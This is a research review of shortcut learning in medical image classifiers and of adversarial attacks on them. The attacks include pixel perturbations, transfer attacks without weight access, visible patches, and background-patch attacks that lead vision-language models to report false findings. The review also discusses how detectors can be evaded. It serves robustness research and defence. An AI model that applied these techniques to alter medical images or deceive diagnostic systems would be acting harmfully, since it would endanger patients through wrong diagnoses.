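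Kina and Petersen measured how much classifiers can rely on chest drains rather than the lungs to detect pneumothorax. They trained classifiers on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases and 25% of the other patients had a drain. They tested each classifier on two sets of images. In the first, every sick patient had a drain and no healthy patient did. In the second, only the healthy patients had drains. A conventional network, DenseNet-121, had an AUC of 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the network usually gave a healthy patient with a drain a higher score than a sick patient without one.

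A rough calculation separates the drain's effect on the score from the disease's. It assumes that the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, and its unit is the standard deviation of those curves. If the disease raises the average score by d and the drain raises it by b, the gap between sick and healthy patients is d + b when only the sick have drains and d − b when only the healthy do. The AUC is Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUCs of 0.995 and 0.226 correspond to gaps of 3.64 and −1.06, which gives d = 1.29 and b = 2.35. The drain therefore affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the disease did.

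Kina and Petersen also tested two medical foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many kinds of medical images. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The AUCs were 0.893 and 0.568 with MedSigLIP, and 0.898 and 0.642 with MedImageInsight. By the same calculation, the drain counted for about 0.8 times as much as the disease with MedSigLIP and 0.6 times as much with MedImageInsight. The foundation models were less affected, but the small classifier still learned the shortcut from them.

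The exact figures are uncertain because each test set had only 100 images. The drain labels for these X-rays also came from another network, although Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions. On a second dataset, with drain labels from an earlier study, DenseNet-121's AUCs were 0.991 and 0.496. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains raised the DenseNet's AUC of 0.226 to 0.73, so the network had also learned something about the disease.

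Classifiers can detect pneumothorax well without relying on drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and still reached AUCs above 0.94. However, its systems also learned from marked locations of the pneumothorax, which most classifiers do not receive.

### Adding and removing artefacts in the same image

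Comparing a classifier's predictions for an image and an edited copy of it rules out differences between patients as the cause of any change. Some artefacts are easy to add. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers on photographs of the same 130 moles and melanomas (*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*). Other researchers have added skin markings or coloured patches. Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder, because the edit has to reconstruct the tissue behind it.

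Weng and colleagues added or removed artefacts in X-rays and skin photographs using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They added some noise to an image and used the model to remove it, while a second classifier, trained to recognise the artefact, steered the result towards including or omitting it. An automatically computed mask limited the changes to a small area. They could then compare the diagnostic classifier's confidence before and after the edit.

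They trained each diagnostic classifier three times, on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the artefact. At 50%, the artefact was equally common in both classes. The changes in average confidence were:

| Artefact and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the artefact | Change after removing it | Change after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 |
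| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The same kind of edit had a large effect after training on strongly correlated data and almost none after training on balanced data. This is good evidence that the correlation gave the artefacts their influence.

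Removing a drain had surprisingly little effect, even at a correlation of 100%, perhaps because the edits were incomplete. On average, they changed the artefact classifier's confidence by 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains, so many drains probably remained partly visible. Drains are harder to erase than compact pacemakers because they are long and thin and often cross the lung. The figures for drains may therefore underestimate the strength of the shortcut.

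The edits also had side effects. In the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, the average change was close to zero, but individual scores moved up or down by 0.12 on average. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator can also learn the correlation between artefact and disease, and alter signs of disease along with the artefact. To reduce that risk, they used only diseased images to train the classifier that steers the edits.

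*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a commercial melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), markings in gentian violet, a surgical ink, raised the melanoma scores of benign moles and increased false alarms. This effect would be expected if doctors had mostly marked suspicious lesions in the training photographs.

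The effect of left and right letters on X-rays is harder to assess because the letters often occur together with other traces of the hospital. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, for example, the "R" occurred together with scanner noise. Similarly, Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers and text usually appear together, a drop in AUC on balanced data cannot show which one the classifier used. Erasing only the letter from an X-ray would test its effect without changing the noise in the rest of the image.

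### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

Researchers can only edit an artefact they already suspect. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues avoided this limitation by hiding the diagnostic region and measuring how well the classifiers still performed. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest dataset, with automatically generated lung masks, and studied five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs (effusion) and partial lung collapse (atelectasis). For glaucoma, they used the 1,345 eye photographs in the Chákṣu dataset, in which experts had outlined the optic disc.

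They prepared five versions of each dataset:

- the full images
- images with the region removed along its outline
- images with a rectangular box around the region removed
- images with only the region inside its outline
- images with only the box around the region

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five, for 25 combinations. Training and testing a network on X-rays without lungs shows whether the rest of the image contains information about the label. Testing a network trained on full X-rays on the images without lungs shows whether an ordinary classifier has learned to use that information.

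On chest X-rays, the answer to both questions was yes. When the networks were trained and tested on the same version of the images, their AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole box removed, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. The networks trained on full images also did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, some of their results on the lungs alone were close to or below chance.

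Sourget and colleagues then gradually enlarged the hidden area. For most conditions, the AUC fell most only after the hidden area covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the whole image was hidden. In the opposite test, which began with only the lungs visible, the networks approached their full-image results only when a wide margin of surrounding tissue was also visible.

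The results for eye photographs were more reassuring, because the classifiers seemed to depend on the region that doctors examine. The AUC was 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 when the hidden area followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a box.

If the cues outside the region belong to one hospital's images, they should be of little use elsewhere. Sourget and colleagues tested the networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 18,000 eye photographs from another dataset, AIROGS, without hiding anything. The AUCs were:

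| Condition | Trained on full images | Trained with the box removed | Trained on the box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Glaucoma | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Most of what the networks had learned from the area outside the box did not transfer. Part of the drop in performance may have occurred because networks trained with a box removed had never seen complete images before. But networks trained only on the contents of the box had not seen complete images either, and they did better on four of the five chest conditions. Even the networks trained on full images performed poorly on pneumothorax, with an AUC of 0.56.

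The radiology resident in the study had five years of experience and examined 75 X-rays, three for each condition in each version. In images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases, both where the lungs had been removed along their outline and none where the whole box had been removed. The resident repeatedly commented on not knowing whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back, which affects how large the heart looks.

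### Pacemakers, image edges and the size of the disc

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to see which parts of the images mattered. SHAP hides segments of an image in many combinations and gives each segment a share of the resulting change in the prediction. In one X-ray, a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart. People with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, but a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart. The heart itself also contributed to the score, so the classifier was using the evidence as well as the shortcut.

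In X-rays without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image, and the researchers could not see why they mattered. A doctor can easily recognise a pacemaker as a shortcut, but an edge with no visible object in it is harder to explain. The cause could be scanner noise or something about how staff took the image. Noise that covers the whole image might not stand out in a map of separate segments.

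In the eye photographs, SHAP highlighted both the optic disc and the boundary of the eye. The boundary differed between the three cameras in the dataset; one added text and another cropped the edges. The disc is relevant because doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the ratio between the disc and the cup, a pale hollow at its centre, but the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease.

Sourget and colleagues tested whether size affected the networks by enlarging the masks for one class only. When the glaucoma images had larger masks, the network trained on the disc alone separated the classes perfectly (AUC 1.0), even with the smallest enlargement they tried. The network may therefore have used the size of the right region instead of relevant features within it, and a map that marks only locations would not show this. The test is not conclusive, because enlarging the mask also uncovers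 a ring of tissue around the disc. Disc size can mislead doctors too, who may overlook glaucoma in small discs and overdiagnose it in large ones.

Comparing the networks' internal representations was less informative. Representations of eye photographs without the disc had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to those of the full photographs, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For the disc alone, the average was 0.69. The higher similarity is only weak evidence that the network ignored the disc, because a photograph without its small disc still shares nearly all its pixels with the original.

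### Other explanations for success without the region

Good performance without the lungs does not prove that a classifier uses an artefact, because real signs may remain visible, such as an enlarged heart or fluid just outside the lung outlines. Removing the whole box avoids much of this problem, since the box also covers the space between the lungs, where most of the heart lies. The AUCs for effusion and for an enlarged heart still remained high.

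Patient characteristics are another possible source. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each patient's birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction, without any images. It reached an AUC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network can probably estimate all three inputs from the shoulders, the neck and the position of the arms. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed from the front, so the beam's direction is related to disease.

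The networks did better than this model for every condition, even on images without the lungs. Age, sex and beam direction therefore explain part of the networks' success, but probably not all of it. A stronger test would compare patients of the same age and sex who were X-rayed in the same position.

The mask can also reveal information. A box hides the outline of the lungs but still shows their height and width. A collapsed lung takes up less space, and fluid can hide the lower part of a lung, so an automatic program might draw a smaller box for a sick patient. The experiment with enlarged disc masks shows that networks can easily pick up such a difference. Researchers could rule this out for lungs by giving every X-ray a box of the same size and position.

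The networks trained on full images may have done poorly on the lungs alone partly because the format was unfamiliar. They had never seen lungs surrounded by black, and the artificial edge changes their responses near the lung boundary. Networks trained and tested on lungs alone did well, so the lungs clearly contained useful information.

The effect of removing the skin around a lesion from a photograph depends on how researchers remove it. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image Classification*, trained and tested melanoma classifiers on several versions of the same photographs. Blackening everything outside the lesion lowered the AUC from 0.872 to 0.825, which suggests that the surrounding skin was useful. But when they also cropped the blackened photographs to the lesion and enlarged them, the AUC was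 0.875, apparently because the more detailed view of the lesion made up for the missing skin.

Mahbod and colleagues' best version of the skin lesion photographs kept a margin of skin around the lesion and cropped away the rest. Its AUC of 0.894 was not significantly higher than that of the full photographs. They also describe an earlier study in which a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.774 on images without the lesion. The classifier may have used real clues in the remaining skin, such as its colour and sun damage, as well as artefacts such as rulers and ink. Masking the lesion can show that there is information outside it, but identifying that information requires a further test, such as erasing the ruler.

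### Lesion focus and accuracy

*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026) examined whether classifiers that concentrate on the lesion are more accurate, as one might expect if shortcuts harm classifiers. Donde used Grad-CAM, Sobol' and RISE to produce attribution maps for 40 skin photographs, half of them showing melanomas, and one person judged by eye whether each map was on the lesion, partly on it or off it.

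For the same classifier, Grad-CAM placed 17 of the 40 maps off the lesion, while RISE placed 11 and Sobol' placed 4. How often the classifier appeared to rely on areas outside the lesion therefore depended heavily on the method.

Donde then continued training the classifier on a mixture of 75% ordinary photographs and 25% photographs with a white background in place of the skin. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of melanomas detected with the share of melanoma predictions that are correct, rose from 0.743 to 0.780. The number of maps fully on the lesion rose from 4 to 8 with Grad-CAM, from 13 to 22 with Sobol' and from 15 to 19 with RISE.

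Donde interprets this as a link between lesion focus and accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With 50% or 90% ordinary photographs, the same procedure lowered the F1 score to 0.673 and 0.663. The improvement therefore depended on one mixture, which Donde had selected because it scored best. Donde also did not compare this classifier with one that received the same extra training on ordinary photographs alone. In addition, 17 of the improved classifier's Grad-CAM maps still focused off the lesion.

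### Shortcuts in medical visual questions

Vision-language models that answer questions about medical images have more ways to avoid looking at the lesion, because the question and the possible answers also contain clues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections. They gave 13 open models the full question, then withheld the image, the question text or both. They also assembled a subset of 1,000 questions, called MedQA-MM, from which they tried to remove shortcuts. The average accuracy was:

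| Information given to the models | Six collections | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and answer options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and answer options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Answer options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

In the six collections, withholding the image lowered the models' scores by less than nine percentage points. A vision-language model that still answers correctly with the lesion masked may therefore have used an artefact elsewhere in the image, or it may not have needed the image at all. Researchers need to compare its answers with those it gives without any image before they can attribute them to pixels outside the lesion.

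In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, which hinted at the answer. When Wang and colleagues evened out these differences without changing the medical content, average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

An automatic search of 13,940 images also found many possible shortcuts, with arrows, circles or other added marks in 4,970 images and devices or other traces of treatment in 955. To measure the effect of the marks, Wang and colleagues erased them from 200 images and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 3.8 points in three of the more affected models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The marks often appeared in other models' explanations too, but those models were about as accurate without them, so a mention of an arrow is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

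An arrow is not always an artefact in the sense used for classifiers, because it may be part of the question, as when a student has to name the structure it points to. It can also help a model find a real lesion, in which case the answer still depends on medical evidence. Devices are similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,347 questions with possible device clues and confirmed only 9 as shortcuts, with another 48 uncertain. They preferred to exclude the confirmed cases rather than erase the devices, because erasing a tube or an implant could damage the image's medical content.

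The low scores on MedQA-MM are hard to interpret because the selection probably favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. Accuracy without the image was 5.2%, well below the roughly 20% that random guessing would give on one of MedQA-MM's source collections. Models that merely lacked information would score close to chance. Adding the question text to the image and options lowered accuracy slightly, from 28.5% to 26.6%. In a sample of 300 wrong answers from three models, an AI judge found that the question text had contributed to the error in 32.

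## Perturbations designed to change a diagnosis

Someone who wants to mislead a classifier can use the classifier itself to work out which pixels to change and whether to raise or lower their values. The arrows and devices in medical question collections, by contrast, got into the images without any intent to mislead a model.

### The search for a perturbation

The search starts with an image x and its correct diagnosis y, and looks for the small change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

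maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the training loss, which training lowers by adjusting the network's weights on fixed images. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise L. For a patient who has the disease, raising the loss means lowering the logit.

‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, so ε = 1/255 allows each pixel to change by up to one grey level. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), which permits larger changes to fewer pixels. Changing all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 gives a length of 0.88. A perturbation of the same length could change the 225 pixels of a small letter by 15 grey levels each.

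Researchers can keep the change out of the diagnostic region by multiplying δ by a mask M that is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses masks this way to confine noise to part of an image. For a visible patch, researchers usually remove the bound ε and limit only the patch's area.

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by ε in a single step. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

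Calculating these gradients requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute network, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target network.

### Attacks on three medical classifiers

Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, with full access to the weights and a limit of 1/255. The results were:

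| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on unaltered images | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy after a single gradient step | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy after projected gradient descent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Two other multi-step methods also reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three image types. On skin photographs, the single-step method was much less effective than the multi-step ones, as one would expect if the gradient changes direction close to the original image.

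Even perturbations limited to 0.3/255 lowered the chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0.6%. Changes this small may be lost when the image is saved to a file. If the original image uses whole grey levels and the attacker saves the altered one in the same format, rounding removes any change of less than half a level.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks because the classifier was already poor. Its AUC of 0.61 is not far above chance, and its 94% accuracy probably reflects a test set in which most people had no pneumothorax. However, Finlayson and colleagues' attack on a much stronger pneumothorax classifier showed that better classifiers can also be vulnerable.

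Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they say typically require a perturbation limit above 8/255. That figure comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong class. The attacks on medical images succeeded if they produced any wrong class, which is easier, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

The first of their two explanations for the vulnerability is texture. They mapped the size of the gradient across several images and found that, in some medical images, the sensitive areas were much larger than in everyday photographs. They suggest that biological texture makes the network sensitive to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so small changes there can affect the output. They consider this only a partial explanation, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too.

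Ma and colleagues' main explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to tell apart many kinds of everyday objects, and its intermediate responses to medical images were simpler than its responses to everyday ones. They then altered images step by step along two directions, one taken from the classifier's gradient and the other from the gradients of separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed almost flat around the everyday ones. They attribute the steep rise to excess capacity, but they did not train a smaller network to see whether it would help.

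### Shifted heatmaps and detectors

Ma and colleagues also compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights the areas that contribute most to a class's score. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the highlight moved from the cat's ear to its face, but in medical images it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They concluded that the attacks act on widespread areas outside the lesion.

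The heatmaps do not show which pixel changes caused the new diagnosis. The attacks could alter every pixel, so by design they made widespread changes, both inside and outside the lesion. A heatmap of the altered image shows which areas support the new prediction, but the changes that produced that prediction may be elsewhere.

In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered only pixels inside the lesion, which a separate network had outlined, yet the heatmaps shifted towards the surrounding tissue. Part of this shift was intentional, because they had designed the perturbations to disrupt the heatmaps as well as the diagnosis. Even so, the result shows that a highlight outside the lesion does not prove that someone changed the pixels there.

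On two-class tasks, Li and colleagues' perturbations changed an average of 89.0% of diagnoses for retinal photographs and 37.4% for skin photographs. These averages include networks that were not used to compute the perturbation. The skin figure better indicates the effect of changes inside a lesion, because the network that outlined the lesions was trained on skin lesions and may have outlined retinal ones less accurately.

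The altered images left traces inside the attacked networks, and Ma and colleagues trained four kinds of detector to recognise them. They report that simple detectors reached an AUC above 0.98 against every attack, but in their results only two of the four did. One measures how densely the training images of the predicted class cluster around the new image in the network's output, and had an AUC of at least 0.99. The second is a standard classifier trained on the network's late features, and had an AUC of at least 0.986. The other two did worse, particularly on skin photographs, where their lowest AUCs were 0.65 and 0.87.

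A detector trained on one kind of attack also recognised the others perfectly, but all the attacks targeted only the diagnostic classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector, which Ma and colleagues did not test. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) that attackers who know of a defence can often get around it easily. Ma and colleagues suggest that perturbations concentrated on diseased tissue might be harder to detect.

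### Non-robust features in medical images

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations reverse patterns that do predict the label, which leaves open how a pattern can be both reliable and so easy to reverse. Suppose that in images of patients with a disease, a faint pattern makes each of 10,000 pixels half a grey level brighter or darker on average, and that in images of healthy patients the pattern is reversed. Random variation of 10 grey levels per pixel would hide the pattern from a human viewer.

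A network can average over all the pixels, which reduces the random variation to 10/√10,000 = 0.1 grey levels. The pattern is then five times as large as the variation and separates the two groups almost perfectly. But changing every pixel by one grey level in the opposite direction, whether or not the pixel is in the lesion, moves the average from +0.5 to −0.5, and the network then classifies the image as healthy.

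Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical classifiers learn such patterns in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They call a feature non-robust if the most damaging perturbation within the limit makes it correlate with a different class.

To isolate the non-robust features, they used a relabelling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues had devised for everyday photographs. They first trained a network on ordinary medical images. For every training image it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and computed a perturbation, of at most 4/255 per pixel, that made the network predict that class. They then relabelled the altered image as that class.

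For pneumonia, some of the new training images were X-rays that plainly showed the disease but were labelled "normal". A radiologist would have considered the labels random. The perturbation had introduced the only systematic connection between image and label.

Mouton and colleagues trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have done no better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was well above chance in all five collections they studied. It was 81.6% for pneumonia, where chance is 50%, and 59.2% for types of tissue under the microscope, where chance is 11%.

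The non-robust features were therefore useful for diagnosis within each collection, but they were also fragile in other ways. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise, compression and similar defects. The networks trained only on non-robust features did little better than chance on most of these, although the pneumonia network still performed well. Ordinary networks also did worse, with their balanced accuracy on tissue images falling from 88.6% to 24.9%. Mouton and colleagues suspect that relying on non-robust features caused both declines.

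The experiment used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one type of convolutional network, so results may differ for larger scans and vision transformers. The perturbations covered the whole image, so the experiment does not show whether the useful patterns lay in the diseased tissue, the background or both.

Crawford and colleagues found that some perturbations exploit flaws in a single network's weights rather than useful patterns. A second network could learn from a mixture of both kinds of perturbation.

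### Network size

Non-robust features do not explain why some networks withstand perturbations better than others. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, made the comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' study. They trained a simple five-layer network and four ResNets of increasing depth on three kinds of medical images. On unaltered images, all of them reached an accuracy of 95% to 97%. After projected gradient descent, accuracy was:

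| Network | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

These figures exaggerate the typical difference, because for each image type Rodriguez and colleagues chose the perturbation strength that gave the largest gap between the best and worst networks. The evidence that network size causes the difference is also mixed. ResNet-8 did better than the deeper ResNets, but accuracy did not fall consistently with depth after ResNet-20. The largest gap on X-rays and skin photographs was between the five-layer network and ResNet-8, which differ in design as well as depth.

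Gradient maps for the five-layer network concentrated on the medically relevant areas and changed little under attack. ResNet-50's maps were scattered, often over areas unrelated to the disease. Rodriguez and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger network had learned more non-robust features. On this view, a network's size affects its vulnerability by changing which features it learns.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested seven network architectures and found that the choice made little difference to vulnerability. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that all seven were large standard networks, so the study could not show whether a much simpler one would be safer.

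Hirano and colleagues computed a single perturbation for each classifier and added it to every test image. With Inception V3, a widely used convolutional network, this changed the prediction for 92.2% of skin photographs, 70.2% of retinal scans and 81.7% of chest X-rays. Random perturbations of the same size changed 14.1%, 1.0% and 2.4% of predictions, respectively. The computed perturbations were almost invisible, with a Euclidean length 4% of an average image's for skin and chest, and 6% for the retina.

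Because the perturbation was the same for every patient, it could not follow the outline of each lesion. But it still overlapped the lesions, so these results do not show that changing the background alone would have changed the diagnosis.

For chest X-rays, the perturbation changed only about 50% of the predictions of another network, VGG16, but still made the classifier useless. With the perturbation added, the network classified most of the X-rays as pneumonia, whatever they showed. About half of the predictions stayed the same because half of the test patients had pneumonia, not because the network partly resisted the perturbation.

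### Pretraining and attacks without access

Many medical classifiers start from a network that has already learned to recognise everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. Bortsova and colleagues asked whether this shared starting point makes it easier to attack a classifier without access to its weights. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on another of the same architecture. The target's AUC before and after the attack was:

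| Starting point of both networks | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Random weights | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |

Pretraining made the attacks more effective on retinal photographs and chest X-rays but less effective on tissue images. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer increased most where pretraining had most improved diagnosis, and that pretraining had not improved diagnosis on tissue images. They suggest that networks which benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, and so have similar decision boundaries. The pattern was the same when the two networks had different architectures, so identical starting weights cannot be the only reason.

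The attack was also weaker when the attacker's network and the target network were trained on different images. For randomly initialised retinal classifiers, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 when both networks were trained on the same images, to 0.56 when the attacker's network was trained on an equally large set of different images, and to 0.75 when that set was half the size. Keeping the training data secret therefore offers some protection, but not enough to rely on.

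Pretraining explains how well a perturbation transfers from one network to another, but it is not needed to explain why a network is vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. The results also qualify the claim that medical classifiers are easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues found that when the attacker had no access to the target network, perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect. Perturbations at the study's limit of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels, were already faintly visible on X-rays.

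Their control experiment is particularly useful for separating adversarial effects from those of ordinary noise. They took each perturbation and randomly rearranged its pixel values, so that the amount of change stayed exactly the same but the arrangement did not. With single-step perturbations at the same limit, the average results for networks without pretraining were:

| AUC | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
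|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Rearranged perturbation | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Original perturbation | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Almost all of the drop in performance came from the perturbation's arrangement. The rearranged version had much effect only at higher strengths, and then mainly on retinal photographs, where the AUC fell to 0.73 at three times the limit.

This control bears on a claim by Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*. A single gradient step that changed pixels by at most 2.1% of the brightness range lowered their chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They argue that scanner differences and image compression change pixels by similar amounts, so classifiers in clinics may already be failing in this way. But compression would have a similar effect only if its pixel changes happened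 to form a harmful arrangement, and their experiment included neither compressed images nor rearranged noise. It was also small, with 600 training images and 150 test images.

### Visible patches away from the object

An attacker can also confine a perturbation to a small area and make it as strong as necessary. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised square patches of visible noise covering about 2% of a photograph. According to *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, such patches could mislead a network even when placed away from the main object.

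In one experiment, Karmon and colleagues chose images, wrong classes and patch positions at random, then tried to make the network predict the chosen class with high confidence by changing only the patch, which covered 2% of the image. They succeeded in 79% of cases, and the chosen class became the network's top prediction in 91%. However, the patches contained values beyond the darkest black and brightest white that an image file can hold. The figures therefore show how strongly a small part of the input can affect the network, but overstate what a printed sticker or an edited X-ray could achieve.

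The result shows that a patch can change a prediction even when the evidence elsewhere in the image is intact. If the network responds strongly enough to the patch, that response can outweigh its response to the object itself, as the extreme corner score did in the pooling example. The equivalent test for a medical classifier would place the patch outside the diagnostic region and compare its effect with that of an ordinary object of the same size, such as a label.

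### Background changes in vision-language models

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the background directly in *When Background Matters*. They collected 1,000 medical images with written findings, used a program to outline the diagnostic region in each image automatically, and allowed changes only in ten square patches outside it. Each pixel in those patches could change by up to 16 grey levels (16/255), far more than Ma and colleagues used.

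The attack did not require access to the models it targeted. Ghosh and colleagues computed the perturbations on four public networks that relate images to text. They optimised the background patches so that these networks' internal representations of them would resemble those of a target containing a false diagnosis. They also tried to draw the networks' attention away from the diagnostic region. They then gave the altered images to six other vision-language models and prompted them to describe the findings.

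GPT-4 compared each model's answers before and after the attack and gave a score from 0 to 1, with high scores when an important diagnostic detail had changed but the type of scan and the general context had not. Averaged over the six image types, the scores were 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, 0.48 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.40 for MedVLM-R1.

GPT-4's instructions define scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as a partial or ambiguous change and scores of 0.2 or 0.3 as no meaningful change, so an average of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of diagnoses changed. It could result from many ambiguous changes or from a mix of serious errors and unchanged answers. The score also compares the two answers with each other, not with the patient's real diagnosis, so a model that was wrong from the start could still receive a high score.

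The full attack combined image and text signals. Ghosh and colleagues also tested parts of it separately on three of the models:

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Image and text | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Image and text, without redirecting attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The image-only version was much weaker. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, its average score was in the range that GPT-4's instructions describe as no meaningful change. The text-only version was stronger than the image-only version on all three models, and on MedVLM-R1 it was nearly as strong as the full attack.

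The meaning of the two labels is unclear. If the text-only version had left the image unchanged, the similarity between the original and altered images would be 1, but the reported similarity is 0.81. "Text only" may therefore describe the signal used to compute the perturbation rather than the part of the input that changed. If so, the table does not cleanly separate the effect of background pixels from the effect of words.

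The study also lacks a control with random noise. A model's description can change for reasons unrelated to the attack, and any noise of 16 grey levels might affect it. Rearranging the perturbation within the same ten patches, as Bortsova and colleagues did for whole images, would show how much of the effect depends on the perturbation's design.

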